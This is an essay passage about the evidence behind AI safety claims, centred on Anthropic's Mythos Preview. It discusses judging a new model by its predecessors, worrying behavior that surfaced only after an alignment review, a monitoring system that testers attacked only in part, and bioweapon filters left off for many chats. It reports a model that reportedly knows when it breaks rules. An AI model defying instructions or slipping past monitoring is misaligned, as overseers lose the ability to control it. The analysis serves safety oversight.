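Another argument uses the record of earlier models. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how Anthropic made this argument for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Opus 4.6 and its predecessors had been in use for some time without consistently defying instructions, which was some evidence that the new model wouldn't either. The argument substitutes old models for a new one, so it relies on the side-claim that the new model's greater ability doesn't change how it behaves. Anthropic conceded that its standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models.

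Tests of Mythos Preview didn't fully show how the model would behave in use. Anthropic had added a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most worrying behavior appeared only afterward. The institute therefore wants developers to rely more on gradual release and live monitoring.

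Claims about monitoring and other safeguards also need side-claims. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected it to clarify that testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. The company disclosed a larger gap in its August report. Its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million contractor chats over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Even good test results for the filters couldn't support any claim about chats that never passed through them.
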